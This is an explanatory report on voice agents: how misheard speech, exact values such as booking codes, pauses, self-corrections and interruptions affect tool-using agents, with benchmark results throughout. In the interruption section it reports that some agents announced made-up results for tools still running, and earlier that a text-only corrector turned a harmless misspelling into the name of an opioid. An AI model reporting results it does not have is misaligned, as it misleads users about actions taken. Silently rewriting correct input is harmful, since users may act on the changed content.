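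Shapley retention gives each intention a fixed share of the task's value and adds up the shares that survive. The shares come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The method restores the three intentions one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averages the points each one adds. The path adds nothing if it comes first, half a point if second and a full point if last, so its share is 0.5. Each figure adds half a point if the path is already in place and nothing otherwise, so its share is 0.25. When only the path is lost, the two figures remain, and Shapley retention is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

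| Lost from the transcript | Intentions kept | Native projection | Shapley retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The March total | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The file path | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both figures | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Native projection is the better guide to whether the task will succeed, but Shapley retention is more useful for judging a partial improvement. If a fix recovers one figure while the path is still wrong, Shapley retention rises from 0 to 0.25, or from 0.25 to 0.5, while native projection stays at zero.

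To test whether these measures predict how well the agent performs, Chiba and colleagues correlated them with its scores on 50 of the tasks, under ten kinds of input. They left out the ten safety tasks because a transcript that loses a harmful instruction can raise the agent's score on them. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Measure | Across 500 pairs of task and input | Across the ten inputs' averages |
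|---|---|---|
| Word and character error rate | 0.220 | 0.514 |
| Semantic distance | 0.218 | 0.606 |
| Answer error rate | 0.286 | 0.916 |
| Share of intentions kept | 0.349 | 0.895 |
| Shapley retention | 0.399 | 0.902 |
| Native projection | 0.466 | 0.870 |

Answer error rate measures how often a model answers questions incorrectly from the transcript. It compares whole interfaces about as well as the task-based measures do, so a developer who only wants to choose a recogniser may not need to analyse a grader. The task-based measures are more useful for predicting which tasks will fail, but their predictions are still limited. Based on the squared correlations, native projection accounts for about 22% of the variation in scores, and word error rate for about 5%. Most of the rest presumably comes from the agent and random variation between runs.

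The abstract of *Talk2Agent* ties this improvement to 32 hours of real human speech, but the task scores behind the improvement came from the synthetic recordings. GPT-5.6-Luna both ran the tasks and judged the transcripts. It judged them without the scores, but it might mark an intention as kept because it is good at decoding that particular error.

Native projection also underestimates how well an agent performs. For Parakeet's transcripts of the 50 tasks, it averaged 7.73%, while the agent scored 22.64%. The measure treats a lost intention as unrecoverable, but an agent can sometimes work out what the speaker meant by listing the folder and finding march_final.csv.

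### Giving the recogniser a list of words

A developer often knows some of the words a user is likely to say, such as the names in a contact list or the files in a folder. Contextual biasing supplies these words to the recogniser in advance. The recogniser writes its transcript piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time, and biasing makes it more likely to choose a supplied word when the sound fits.

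Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared ways of doing this. Their most accurate extension of Whisper adds every entry on the list to the recogniser's vocabulary, so the recogniser can write an unfamiliar surname in one step instead of assembling it from fragments. On speech from YouTube videos, the error rate on listed words fell from 48.07% to 5.73%. The overall word error rate reflected little of this improvement, falling only from 5.79% to 4.86%, because the listed words were such a small part of the speech.

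Language models that accept audio can take the list as part of their written instructions. This is easier to set up, and the model can also use a description of the subject instead of a list. But it is much less accurate with long lists. On the YouTube speech, Qwen3-Omni got 5.08% of the listed words wrong when the list held only words from the clip. With 250 irrelevant words added, the error rate rose to 26.98%, compared with 6.69% for the modified Whisper. Checking beforehand which words are probably in the recording restores most of the accuracy, but requires a separate pass over the audio for every word on the list.

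A list of spellings doesn't give a model the pronunciation of an unusual word. In *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues*, Novitasari, Fukuda and colleagues at IBM (2026) paired listed words with common words that sound partly like them. Combined with training the model to predict where the listed words occur, this cut errors on the listed words by 16.3%.

In *Talk2Agent*, biasing had no dependable effect. The word lists came from text in the files and screens available to the agent. On WildClawBench, they raised Parakeet's score from 24.20% to 25.28% and Gemini's from 40.84% to 43.15%, both within the spreads. With human speech on OSWorld, Parakeet's score changed by no more than 0.13 points with either of two agents. Huber and Waibel, by contrast, had given every clip a list that included its rare words. A list gathered from a folder may lack the word the speaker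 uses, and even a correctly heard word helps only if the rest of the task goes well.

### Repairing the transcript afterwards

The other remedy is to have a language model correct the transcript before the agent acts on it. A model with access to the folder's file names can easily correct "march final.csv" to "march_final.csv", but it can also change words that were transcribed correctly.

A corrector lowers the word error rate when it repairs wrong words or removes surplus ones, and raises it when it damages correct words or adds new ones. The overall rate shows only the net effect. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) counts the improvements and the damage separately. When Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own transcripts without access to the audio, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of those that had been perfect, depending on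 the set of recordings, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio.

On English medical dictation, the text-only corrector changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When another recogniser transcribed the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", the corrector changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid. Both spellings count as one wrong word, so the error rate stayed the same even though the corrector had replaced a harmless misspelling with the name of a real and dangerous drug.

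The instructions had to differ depending on whether the model had the audio, so the audio may not explain all of the improvement. But the text-only instructions were stricter and told the model to leave a passage alone if it was unsure. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited anything and didn't show the same pattern.

Transcript correction can work better when it targets likely errors. Gu and colleagues had a language model use fixed criteria to find passages whose meaning was probably wrong, then repair them. This reduced meaning-changing errors to 5.31% of words and characters in Mandarin lessons, compared with 6.96% after unguided repair, and to 3.93% of words in English talks, compared with 5.11%.

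Chiba and colleagues allowed their corrector, GPT-5.4, to restore punctuation and technical terms only where the agent's workspace supported the change. Before seeing any results, they selected the tasks with the most relevant material in the workspace, including 15 of the 50 non-safety tasks. Repairing Parakeet's transcripts raised the agent's score from 40.60% to 52.45% on those 15 tasks, and from 22.64% to 22.68% on all 50.

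In the 15 tasks, the corrector had real file names and terms to compare with the garbled ones. In the others it had less to work from but still recovered a good deal. Over all 50 tasks, Shapley retention rose from 33.39% to 54.84%, while native projection rose only from 7.73% to 23.24%. Many transcripts therefore regained some intentions but still lacked one that the others depended on. The agent often fails to complete tasks even with typed instructions, and Chiba and colleagues conclude that this variability hid the improvement in the transcripts.

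That may be right, but if the 15 tasks gained almost 12 points and the average over all 50 didn't move, the other 35 must have lost about five points on average. Either chance variation between runs can shift a group's score by that much, in which case part of the gain on the 15 may be chance too, or the corrector did some harm that didn't show up in the count of intentions. Repair also lowered Gemini's score on the full set of 60 tasks from 40.84% to 37.32%. Gemini's transcripts were already good, so the corrector had more opportunities to introduce errors than to fix them.

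A developer could reasonably limit repair to names and terms that the agent can look up, and also give the corrector the audio. For the dentist request, that would do little to fix "Thursday" in place of "Friday". Both are common words, so a list of likely terms wouldn't help, and the calendar has a dentist appointment on each day. Because the transcript has the speaker correcting "Thursday" to "Thursday", a model with access to the calendar might infer that they meant Friday. That would be a good guess, but a model allowed to make such guesses could also change "hair" to "hearing".

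## Capturing names, numbers and codes exactly

An agent can sometimes work out a misheard everyday word from context, but context is little help with a code. Suppose the dental practice won't move an appointment without its booking reference, B7DP3. Nothing else in the conversation makes P more likely than B as the fourth character. The reference is an exact value, meaning a name, number, date, code or file name that a tool accepts only if every character is right.

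This code is also awkward to say aloud. In English, B, D and P rhyme with each other and with "three", so only the "seven" stands out. If an agent can't tell B, D and P apart, the code it heard could be any of 27.

### What a recogniser gets right first time

Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, measured how often speech recognisers transcribe such values correctly. They had 85 people dictate 300 workplace messages containing 1,482 values, then ran 19 recogniser set-ups on the recordings, with no list of likely words and no later correction. A value counted as right if the transcript left only one way to read it. For example, "212 555 0104" passed without its hyphens, but "dry run" failed as a transcript of the command option `--dry-run`.

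The best recogniser got 91.8% of the values right, but it got every value right in only 68.7% of the recordings. Across all 19 set-ups, numbers, dates, times and amounts were right 93.7% of the time, and identifiers such as reference numbers 87.3%. Median accuracy was only 63.1% for email addresses and 46.8% for web addresses. The speakers read from scripts in a deliberate dictation style and said the symbols aloud, so recognisers would probably do worse with a hurried caller.

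The recogniser with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, got 84.5% of the values right, while one with a word error rate of 5.9% got 91.8% right. Across all the set-ups, the correlation between word error rate and the share of values right was only −0.28. It was −0.73 in an earlier version of the study, which used 12 set-ups and scored word errors differently, so the strength of the relationship is still very uncertain.

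Getting one value wrong can prevent an agent from completing later steps. In phone conversations simulated by Bogavelli and colleagues, cascades that transcribed fewer than 70% of the key values correctly completed 37% of their tasks, while the others completed 60%. The study tested only seven cascades, each with a different combination of parts, so weaker language models may explain some of the gap.

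In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested audio-native agents on customer-service calls and reviewed 91 failures. The main obstacle was identifying the caller. The agents were told to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, but they got some wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and then could not go on to the task.

### The procedure, worked on B7DP3

Spelling is therefore only one part of a safe procedure. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* describes most of the other parts for developers who use its voice models. The table shows the booking reference going through the whole procedure, including one mishearing.

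| Step | What happens | Value the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks for the booking reference and nothing else. | none |
| Spell | The agent asks for a word for each letter. The caller says "B for Bob, seven, D for David, P for pear, three", and the agent hears "bear". | B7DB3 |
| Read back | The agent repeats it as "bravo, seven, delta, bravo, three". | B7DB3 |
| Correct | The caller says that the fourth character is P, for "papa". | B7DP3 |
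| Confirm | The agent repeats the whole corrected code, and the caller agrees. | B7DP3 |
| Validate | The practice's system finds a booking for Friday 11 December at 11:00. | B7DP3 |
| Submit | The agent uses the reference to move the appointment. | B7DP3 |

OpenAI advises asking the caller for one value at a time, because several values in one answer can run together. The agent has to turn what it hears into the form the software expects. It should keep any dash or underscore the caller says but not add others, and it should ask again if a spoken number could plausibly be read two ways.

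People have long used a word to identify each letter when spelling aloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added support for this in November 2021 to Lex, its service for building conversational bots. According to AWS's *Introducing spelling support in Amazon Lex* (2021), callers can say "M as in Mary" to distinguish M from N, or spell out a name to distinguish Chris from Kris. But the words also need to sound different from each other, and people who make them up on the spot may choose "pear" for P, which can be mistaken for "bear". Pilots say "papa" and "bravo", which are hard to confuse. *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet*, a 1996 paper on designing such a word list, argues that properly chosen words can prevent some errors and help detect others.

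Bogavelli and colleagues found that many cascades often failed to respond when the caller spelled something out or said only a word or two. Developers should test whether their agent responds to spelling before relying on a prompt that asks for it.

Reading a value back lets the caller catch a mistake only if the wrong version sounds different from the right one. OpenAI recommends reading numbers digit by digit, since saying them as one large number can hide an error. In its example for email addresses, the agent spells out the name. Spelling works for many names, but on a poor line, a caller listening to "B, seven, D, B, three" may hear the code they expect and say yes. Code words for the letters are safer here. For the message to Jon, repeating only the first name would not show which contact the agent had chosen, but saying "Jon Reyes" would.

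OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* suggests asking only about the unclear part, for example, "Was the last letter B or D?" This can save time, but the caller's answer may be just as hard to hear as the original letter.

After a correction, the agent should repeat the entire value, because it may have changed the wrong character. The agent can also make errors when it speaks. Bogavelli and colleagues found that agents' speech errors fell mostly on codes and other strings of letters and digits. If the agent misreads a reference that the caller knows, the caller can object, but the agent may then change a value it had stored correctly. A caller who is given a new confirmation number has nothing to check it against.

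If the lookup finds no booking, OpenAI advises having the agent read out the value it used and ask what is wrong with it before asking for a different identifier. A user who confirms that the code is B7DP3 has confirmed only the code, and the agent may still need approval to move the appointment.

### Leaving the method to the agent

Most current voice models can carry out these steps, but they don't reliably choose to. *τ-Elicitation*, published in September 2026, tests both. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent calls a customer back to ask for a missing value and submits it once. The tasks cover ten types of value, with 20 tasks for each, and the software checks whether the final database entry exactly matches the correct text.

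The simulated caller gives a value when the agent asks for it, spells accurately on request and corrects faulty read-backs. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty is in capturing and repairing speech, not in understanding the job.

Four voice configurations attempted the tasks: OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and xAI's Grok Voice. One version of the instructions required the record to be exactly right and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but let the agent choose the method. The other required spelling or read-back, correction and confirmation before the agent submitted anything.

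An agent passes the main measure, Pass³, only if it captures the value in three different conditions. One is an ordinary call, another adds heavy background noise, dropouts and muffling, and the third adds interruptions and restarts. The caller's voice may also change between them. Elsewhere, Pass³ often means passing the same test three times.

Agents that chose their own method passed 14–41% of the tasks in all three conditions. The prescribed procedure raised this to 37–54% and added 21–28 seconds to each call. Every configuration improved by at least 14 points, which is strong evidence that developers should prescribe the method when a value has to be exact.

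Extra reasoning helped less reliably. Moving gpt-realtime-2 from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised its score from 15% to 20% when it chose its own method, but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% when it followed the procedure. Each condition ran only once in the main comparison, so either change could be partly due to chance.

Chance matters a good deal in this test. At its highest reasoning setting and with the prescribed procedure, gpt-realtime-2 attempted the ordinary calls three times and passed 74.5%, 75.5% and 77% of them. It passed 103 of the 200 tasks in all three runs, failed 11 in all three, and had mixed results on the other 86. The model could therefore get most of the values right, and a second attempt often had a real chance of success. When the three different conditions replaced the three repeats, the number of tasks passed every time fell to 77.

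Real callers may get worse results than the simulated one, which received the agent's words as text. It could not mishear a read-back, and defects in the agent's speech did not affect the score. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of the utterances checked had a clear defect. The test covers only English, one simulator and models from three providers. Soham Ray works for Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and his co-author Victor Barres works for Mercor. Both companies supported the research, so an independent test with human callers would be valuable.

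### Dates, codes and medicines

Success varied widely by type of value. When agents chose their own method, they captured dates in all three conditions 60% of the time, phone numbers 47%, codes 25%, email addresses 8% and medication names 2% (one success in 60).

Each part of a date has a limited set of possible values, and a phone number contains only digits in a familiar pattern. An agent that hears a month unclearly has only twelve to choose from, but it may have to spell the name of an unfamiliar medicine from its sounds, and many spellings will look plausible.

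The medicines came from an existing drug vocabulary, but the agents didn't receive the list. A pharmacy's agent could have one, and Huber and Waibel's results with supplied word lists suggest that it would help a recogniser considerably, although similar drug names would still need checking. A word list helps less with a booking reference because the characters need not form a word.

### Errors that survive a check

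Agents seem to recognise some of their mistakes but often fail to correct them. In *τ-Elicitation*, gpt-realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting initially captured the wrong value 69% of the time when it chose its own method. It checked 66% of those errors, and only 27% of the ones it checked ended up correct.

At those rates, the agent would capture 69 of 100 values incorrectly the first time. It would check about 46 of those and repair about 12, leaving roughly a third of all the values wrong despite a check. It would not check the other 23.

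Gemini repaired 37% of the errors it checked, and Grok repaired 24%. Grok checked nearly everything, whether right or wrong, and had the highest overall success despite its low repair rate. It started with an advantage because only 42% of its first captures were wrong, and this probably mattered more than its ability to repair errors.

Agents often kept the original error or invented a replacement. Among 347 values captured wrongly at first, the recovery rate was 10% with no repair step, 26% with a read-back alone, 24% with spelling alone and 35% with both. The agents decided which values to check, so these figures don't prove that the extra steps caused the higher recovery rates. They do show that asking the caller to spell something doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the answer.

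The agents also didn't check more often with the caller voices they handled worst. Each system's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with its worst voice than with its best, though only Gemini's results gave good statistical evidence of a real difference among the five voices. Even so, a developer can't assume that an agent will take more care with the callers who need it.

### Several values in one call

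A caller may have to give a name, a date of birth and a booking reference before the agent can do anything. If each value has a 77% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of them right falls quickly:

- one value: 0.77, or 77%
- two values: 0.77 × 0.77, or 59%
- three values: 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or 46%

In *τ-Elicitation*, calls with three values succeeded 53% of the time. Individual values in those calls were right 75% of the time, so if errors were independent, only 42% of the calls would have succeeded. The errors probably cluster in calls where the voice is hard to understand.

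Baumgartner and colleagues' recordings show a similar decline without any conversation. Recognisers got about 84% of the values right in recordings with three values and about 85% in those with seven or eight, but the share of recordings with no wrong value fell from 63.5% to 41.4%. Accuracy on single values can therefore greatly overstate the chance of completing a long form without an error.

One remedy is to check each value as it arrives and let the agent retry if it is wrong. On the tasks with two or three values, agents following the prescribed procedure succeeded 64% of the time when they submitted all the values together and 82% of the time with field-by-field validation and retry. That 18-point gain is large enough to take seriously, although the multi-value part of the study was exploratory. The study tested validation and retry together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

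A real service can't validate every value so well. A lookup should catch most errors in B7DP3, because five characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits allow about 60 million codes. If a practice has 10,000 bookings with randomly assigned codes, a random wrong code would match one of them about once in 6,000 attempts. But if it numbers its bookings from 0000 to 9999, every wrong four-digit number belongs to another booking. The agent should then compare the record with what it already knows, in this case that the caller has a dentist appointment on Friday 11 December.

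An agent may have no record to compare a new customer's email address with. Software can reject an address with no @ sign, but the format doesn't show whether the name should be "chen" or "chan", so the caller has to check the spelling. On a device with a screen, the agent could show the address and let the caller correct it by typing.

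## Handling corrections, pauses and interruptions

An agent has to judge when a spoken request is complete, because the speaker doesn't press a key to send it. The agent can misjudge this even when it has heard every word correctly. People also change their minds partway through a sentence, say "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking, and turn to speak to somebody else in the room.

### Deciding that the speaker has finished

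The simplest way to detect the end of a speaker's turn is to combine a voice activity detector with a timer. When the detector picks up no speech for a set time, the system treats the turn as over and acts on what it has heard. *Everything Counts* (2025) reports that developers can adjust how much silence ends a turn, and that the commercial version of the Pepper robot relies on silence alone by default.

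Suppose the person with the dentist appointments pauses for 0.7 seconds after "Thursday dentist". If the timer runs for half a second, the agent receives "Um, move my Thursday dentist" as a finished request and starts work on the appointment on the 10th. The correction arrives as a new turn, and an agent that fails to connect it with the earlier words will move the wrong appointment. A one-second timer would keep the request whole but add half a second to every exchange, even after a plain "yes", which comes to ten seconds over a call with twenty turns.

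*TamilEOT* (2026) points out that the detector responds to sound, not to what the speaker intends, so no single setting suits both a pause for thought and a finished sentence. Sensitivity matters too. In *DuplexWorld*, a test of commercial voice agents, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) found that one synthetic voice never triggered the agent in 27 sessions at the default sensitivity. A more sensitive setting largely solved the problem. A caller can't tell whether an agent has failed to detect their voice or is deliberately not responding.

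Newer systems predict whether the speaker has finished. *FireRedChat* (2025) defines the end of a turn as the point where the intended message is complete, which may not be where the sound stops. Some models use the rhythm and pitch of the last few seconds of audio. Others estimate from the partial transcript how likely the sentence is to continue. A transcript-based model should classify "Um, move my Thursday dentist" as unfinished because the new time is missing. But the request seems complete after "to next week after three", so if the speaker pauses there, the system could still cut off "and let Jon know".

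In a simulation with Turkish speech, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that a language model trained for the task shortened the delay by only about 0.09 seconds, without causing more interruptions. The paper recommends updating the model's estimate after each word, combining it with the speaker's timing when silence begins, and keeping the silence timer as a fallback.

A system can also separate the moment when speech seems to have stopped from the "commitment boundary", where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can execute (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Voice Agents*). The agent could call list_events during the pause, because reading the calendar changes nothing, but wait to call move_event until it has better evidence of what the speaker wants.

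### Replacing one value and keeping the rest

While the speaker is still talking, the agent can keep a draft of the request and edit it as words arrive.

| Words that arrive | Appointment | New time | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Um, move my Thursday dentist" | dentist, Thursday 10 December | not given | none |
| "no, sorry, the Friday one" | dentist, Friday 11 December | not given | none |
| "to next week after three" | dentist, Friday 11 December | 14–18 December, from 15:00 | none |
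| "and let Jon know" | dentist, Friday 11 December | 14–18 December, from 15:00 | to Jon, with the new time |

The correction changes only the day. "The Friday one" makes sense only with "dentist" from the earlier phrase, so an agent that deleted everything before "no, sorry" would lose both the kind of appointment and the instruction to move it. An agent that kept everything might move both appointments.

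When a speaker makes a false start, such as "Cancel my, actually, just move the dentist to next week", the agent has to discard the original action, here the cancellation. "Actually" can also introduce a correction that leaves the action unchanged, so the agent has to compare the new words with the draft to see what they replace.

### Real speech in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these cases in April with 100 recordings of 12 people. The speakers, some of them non-native, received a scenario and made the request in their own words, mostly into built-in microphones. The recordings contain five kinds of disfluency: fillers such as "um", silent pauses, false starts, self-corrections, and hesitations that repeat or combine fillers and pauses. Many tasks require a chain of tool calls, such as finding a flight and then booking it.

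An agent passed only if it made exactly the expected calls with correct arguments. The figures in the table are percentages, except for the delay, which is measured from the end of the request to the start of the useful part of the answer.

| System | Passed, all tasks | Passed, self-corrections | Replied | Interrupted the speaker | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60.0 | 58.8 | 96.0 | 13.5 | 6.89 |
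| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 19.2 | 4.25 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 14.1 | 7.26 |
| Cascade | 45.0 | 17.6 | 100.0 | 33.0 | 10.12 |
| Grok | 43.0 | 29.4 | 94.0 | 25.5 | 6.65 |
| Ultravox | 41.0 | 35.3 | 96.0 | 47.9 | 8.40 |

GPT-Realtime 1.5 passed the most tasks and interrupted least, but it failed more than 40% of the self-corrections. It did slightly worse on requests with silent pauses, passing 55.6%. The self-correction figures come from very few recordings. Lin and colleagues describe 21 self-correction scenarios, but every score is a multiple of one seventeenth, which suggests that only 17 were scored. If so, GPT-Realtime passed ten, Gemini Live 2.5 eight and the cascade three.

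The cascade combined Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser. It always replied, but it was the slowest system and interrupted a third of the time. It passed 63.9% of single-step tasks and 23.3% of the hardest ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that Whisper sometimes finished its transcript before the correction arrived, so GPT-4o never received the new value.

Under that explanation, the problem lies as much in the end-of-turn settings as in the design. Pahwa and colleagues found the opposite on corrected commands for cars and homes, where their cascade got more complete calls right than the audio-native model did. A cascade may handle corrections well if it receives the whole sentence, so a developer should check for early cut-offs before replacing it.

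In one recording, the speaker changed a flight's destination from Rome to Milan and its date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished, and it searched for Rome. GPT-Realtime called the tool 2.55 seconds after the speaker finished, searched for the right city and date, and reported the result correctly.

Across the whole test, Grok made a call before the speaker had finished in 41.6% of cases, and GPT-Realtime did so in 10.8%. An early search does little harm if the agent repeats it with the new city, although the scoring would presumably fail that agent for making an extra call. An early booking is much harder to correct. The scoring was more lenient about numbers. The language model that judged the arguments had instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, so an agent could convert $1,040 instead of $1,000 and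 pass.

An agent that speaks too early can interrupt the user. Ultravox began 88% of its responses with a filler such as "Let me check on that", and it interrupted almost half the time. Such a phrase helps only if the user has finished speaking. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply in 22 of the 100 scenarios, although it had called tools in most of them. A person who hears nothing may repeat the request, and the agent could then carry it out twice.

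### Speech that should leave the plan alone

A full-duplex agent keeps listening while it talks, so it has to decide which sounds concern it. In *DuplexLedger*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 1,094 test sessions in Chinese and English around four situations. The examples below apply these situations to the dentist request.

| What the agent hears | What it should do | Effect on the request |
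|---|---|---|
| "No, the Friday one" while it is talking | stop and listen | replace the day |
| "Mm-hmm" while it is talking | carry on | none |
| A pause in mid-sentence | wait | none |
| "Dinner's at seven", said to someone else | not reply | none |

A system that stops whenever it detects a voice will treat "mm-hmm" as an interruption, but if it ignores short sounds, it may miss "no". Even when the agent hears "stop" clearly, the word may mean "stop talking" or "don't move the appointment". Stopping the agent's speech doesn't cancel a tool call, so the agent should hold any pending change and ask which the speaker meant. Someone across the room may also be entitled to give instructions, as on the shared devices that *μ-Bench* (2026) tests.

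Reacting quickly and remembering correctly turned out to be separate abilities. Of the five research models Li and colleagues tested, Lychee-FD was the best at stopping. It fell silent within 0.8 seconds of an interruption 90% of the time, but it gave the latest value correctly for only 25.5% of the questions about changed facts. It also adopted 48% of the irrelevant details. The researchers generated the sessions for these tests, which measured what the models remembered, not what they did with tools.

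In August 2026, Bhosale and colleagues tested five commercial agents on tasks in 3,825 conversations with simulated callers. The callers phoned about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and deliveries, or asked for directions while walking through a city. The noisy calls each contained about ten stray sounds or remarks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 correctly ignored 41% of these, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live ignored 74%.

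Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic ignored at least 96% of stray speech in every setting but completed only 1.1% of its tasks. An agent that does very little will rarely react to the wrong thing, so its score for ignoring stray speech is informative only alongside its completion rate. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the highest pass@1, the share of tasks completed correctly on a single attempt, at 49.0%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the best turn-taking score, 0.653 out of 1, and completed 43.3% of its tasks.

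Gemini had the worst turn-taking score, 0.388, because it fell silent while it called tools. That silence bothers callers, but the scoring penalises agents for doing the work as well as for bad timing. Delay also caused problems in the walking tasks, because the pedestrian kept moving and a direction could be out of date by the time the agent gave it.

The completion rates depend heavily on the simulated caller. When Bhosale and colleagues changed only the language model that played the caller, GPT-Realtime-2.1's pass@1 ranged from 26.7% to 57.8%, with 45 conversations per caller model. The callers' voices were also synthetic, so these results are weaker evidence of how agents cope with natural hesitation than Lin and colleagues' recordings.

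Even a real interruption doesn't always call for a new plan. *IHBench* (2026) groups interruptions by the response they need. An impatient user wants the agent to skip an explanation and continue. A user who corrects an earlier answer wants the agent to use the new value without arguing. If a user suddenly asks about unpaid invoices, the agent should answer and then return to the original job.

### Keeping an action tentative

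Li and colleagues also built a memory system that treats each new fact as a proposal. It gives the proposal a score by multiplying four estimates, each between 0 and 1:

score = addressed to the agent × complete × new or changed information × confidence

If a proposed fact's score reaches a threshold, the system saves the fact to memory. It discards proposals that seem incomplete or meant for someone else, and holds ambiguous ones where the agent can't use them. After a correction, the system marks the old value as replaced but keeps it in the record so a developer can trace what happened.

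The same test could control a call to move_event. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the four estimates at the pause after "Thursday dentist" are 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. Their product, the score, is 0.23, so the agent waits. At the end of the sentence, the estimate for completeness rises from 0.30 to 0.95 and the score to 0.73, so the agent can make the call with Friday's appointment. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to set the threshold by testing. Sending a message should probably require a higher score than moving an appointment that the agent can move back.

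On 219 held-out sessions, the memory system raised the share of questions answered with the correct latest value from 4.11% to 8.68% and reduced the use of outdated and irrelevant facts. It also made the agent slower to stop when interrupted. The idea is sensible, but the agent still gets more than nine in ten of these questions wrong, so it isn't ready to be relied on.

### When the call has already gone out

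Some corrections arrive after the agent has started work. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how five commercial agents handled such corrections and other interruptions. The tests ran in November, with simulated tools that took up to a minute to finish. In some cases, the user made five requests and then withdrew one, added another or asked for one result first. In others, the user interrupted the agent's spoken report to ask for a pause or ask a question.

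Each percentage below comes from 20 conversations. The last column gives the share of the report that the user never heard.

| Agent | Left out the withdrawn result | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Lost after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 40 | 100 | 90 | 7 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 90 | 80 | 30 | 61 |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85 | 95 | 55 | 40 |
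| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90 | 90 | 70 | 66 |

All the agents answered the user's question, but most often failed to return to the report the user had interrupted. Suppose an agent has to report that it moved an appointment and whether Jon got a message. It says "Your Friday appointment is now on Tuesday," and the user breaks in with "What time?" If the agent only answers that question, the user never hears about Jon. He et al. point out that an agent may have sent audio that the user's device hasn't played yet, so it needs to track playback to know where to resume.

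Changing one request could also disrupt the others. On average, the agents reported every required result in 80% of conversations when the user made no changes, 74% when the user withdrew a request, and 59% when the user added one. After a change, Grok and Gemini sometimes reported made-up results for tools that were still running.

The test doesn't establish whether the agents cancelled anything, because it counts a withdrawal as successful if the agent leaves out the result, even if the tool runs to the end. That is harmless for a weather lookup, but with move_event the user would not be told about an unwanted change. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 can't show whether agents cancel calls either, because its tools return instantly and leave no pending call to cancel.

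When a user corrects or cancels an instruction, the agent can drop any tool call it hasn't sent. If the call is already running, the agent should cancel it where the tool allows that, then check the result, since the cancellation may arrive too late. If the action has already taken effect, the agent must take another action to reverse it or limit the damage, and tell the user.

None of the five tools in the dentist example can cancel a call. If the agent has already called move_event for Thursday's appointment, it has to wait for the result and check the calendar. If the appointment is now on Tuesday 15 December at 15:30, the agent should first try to move it back to Thursday 10 December at 09:00, which also frees the Tuesday time for Friday's appointment. If another patient has taken the Thursday time, the agent has to explain the problem and ask the speaker what to do, and it should not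 write to Jon until the speaker has answered.

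## Finding what an instruction leaves open

Even if the recogniser gets every word of the dentist request right and the agent waits until the speaker has finished, the agent can't act on the words alone. It needs an exact starting time for move_event and one particular contact for send_message, and the speaker gave neither. An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open something the agent must settle before it can act correctly. Most everyday requests are underspecified in some way.

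### Seven kinds of gap

The examples in this table use the same calendar, contacts and tools as the dentist request.

| Kind of gap | Example | What the agent has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | "Move my Friday dentist." | the new time |
| Several candidates | "Let Jon know." | which of two contacts the speaker means |
| Unclear scope | "Clear my Friday." | whether this includes the dentist or only work meetings |
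| Relative time | "Next week, after three." | the dates and the earliest starting time |
| Unstated preference | "Either day is possible, so just pick one." | which opening would suit the speaker better |
| False assumption | "Move my Wednesday dentist." | what the speaker meant, since Wednesday has no appointment |
| No suitable tool | "Phone the practice about parking." | whether any available tool can do this |

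The last two need not be vague. "Move my Wednesday dentist to Tuesday the 15th at half past three" supplies every value, but it describes an appointment that doesn't exist. An agent that picks the nearest real appointment without telling the user has changed the request.

The agent also discovers these gaps at different times. It can spot a missing argument as soon as it compares the request with the schema. It learns that there are two possible Jons only when find_contact returns both. It may never notice that a request's scope is unclear. "Clear my Friday" leads to valid tool calls whichever way the agent reads it, so a wrong choice produces no error message.

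Missing information was the most common fault in an early count. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers each write one instruction for each of 100 programming interfaces, 1,000 in all, and sorted the faulty ones. Of the faulty instructions, 56.0% lacked something the software needed, 17.3% contained wrong information such as a mistyped password, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% had more than one possible meaning. The volunteers invented requests to fit an interface, so people with real tasks may leave out different things.

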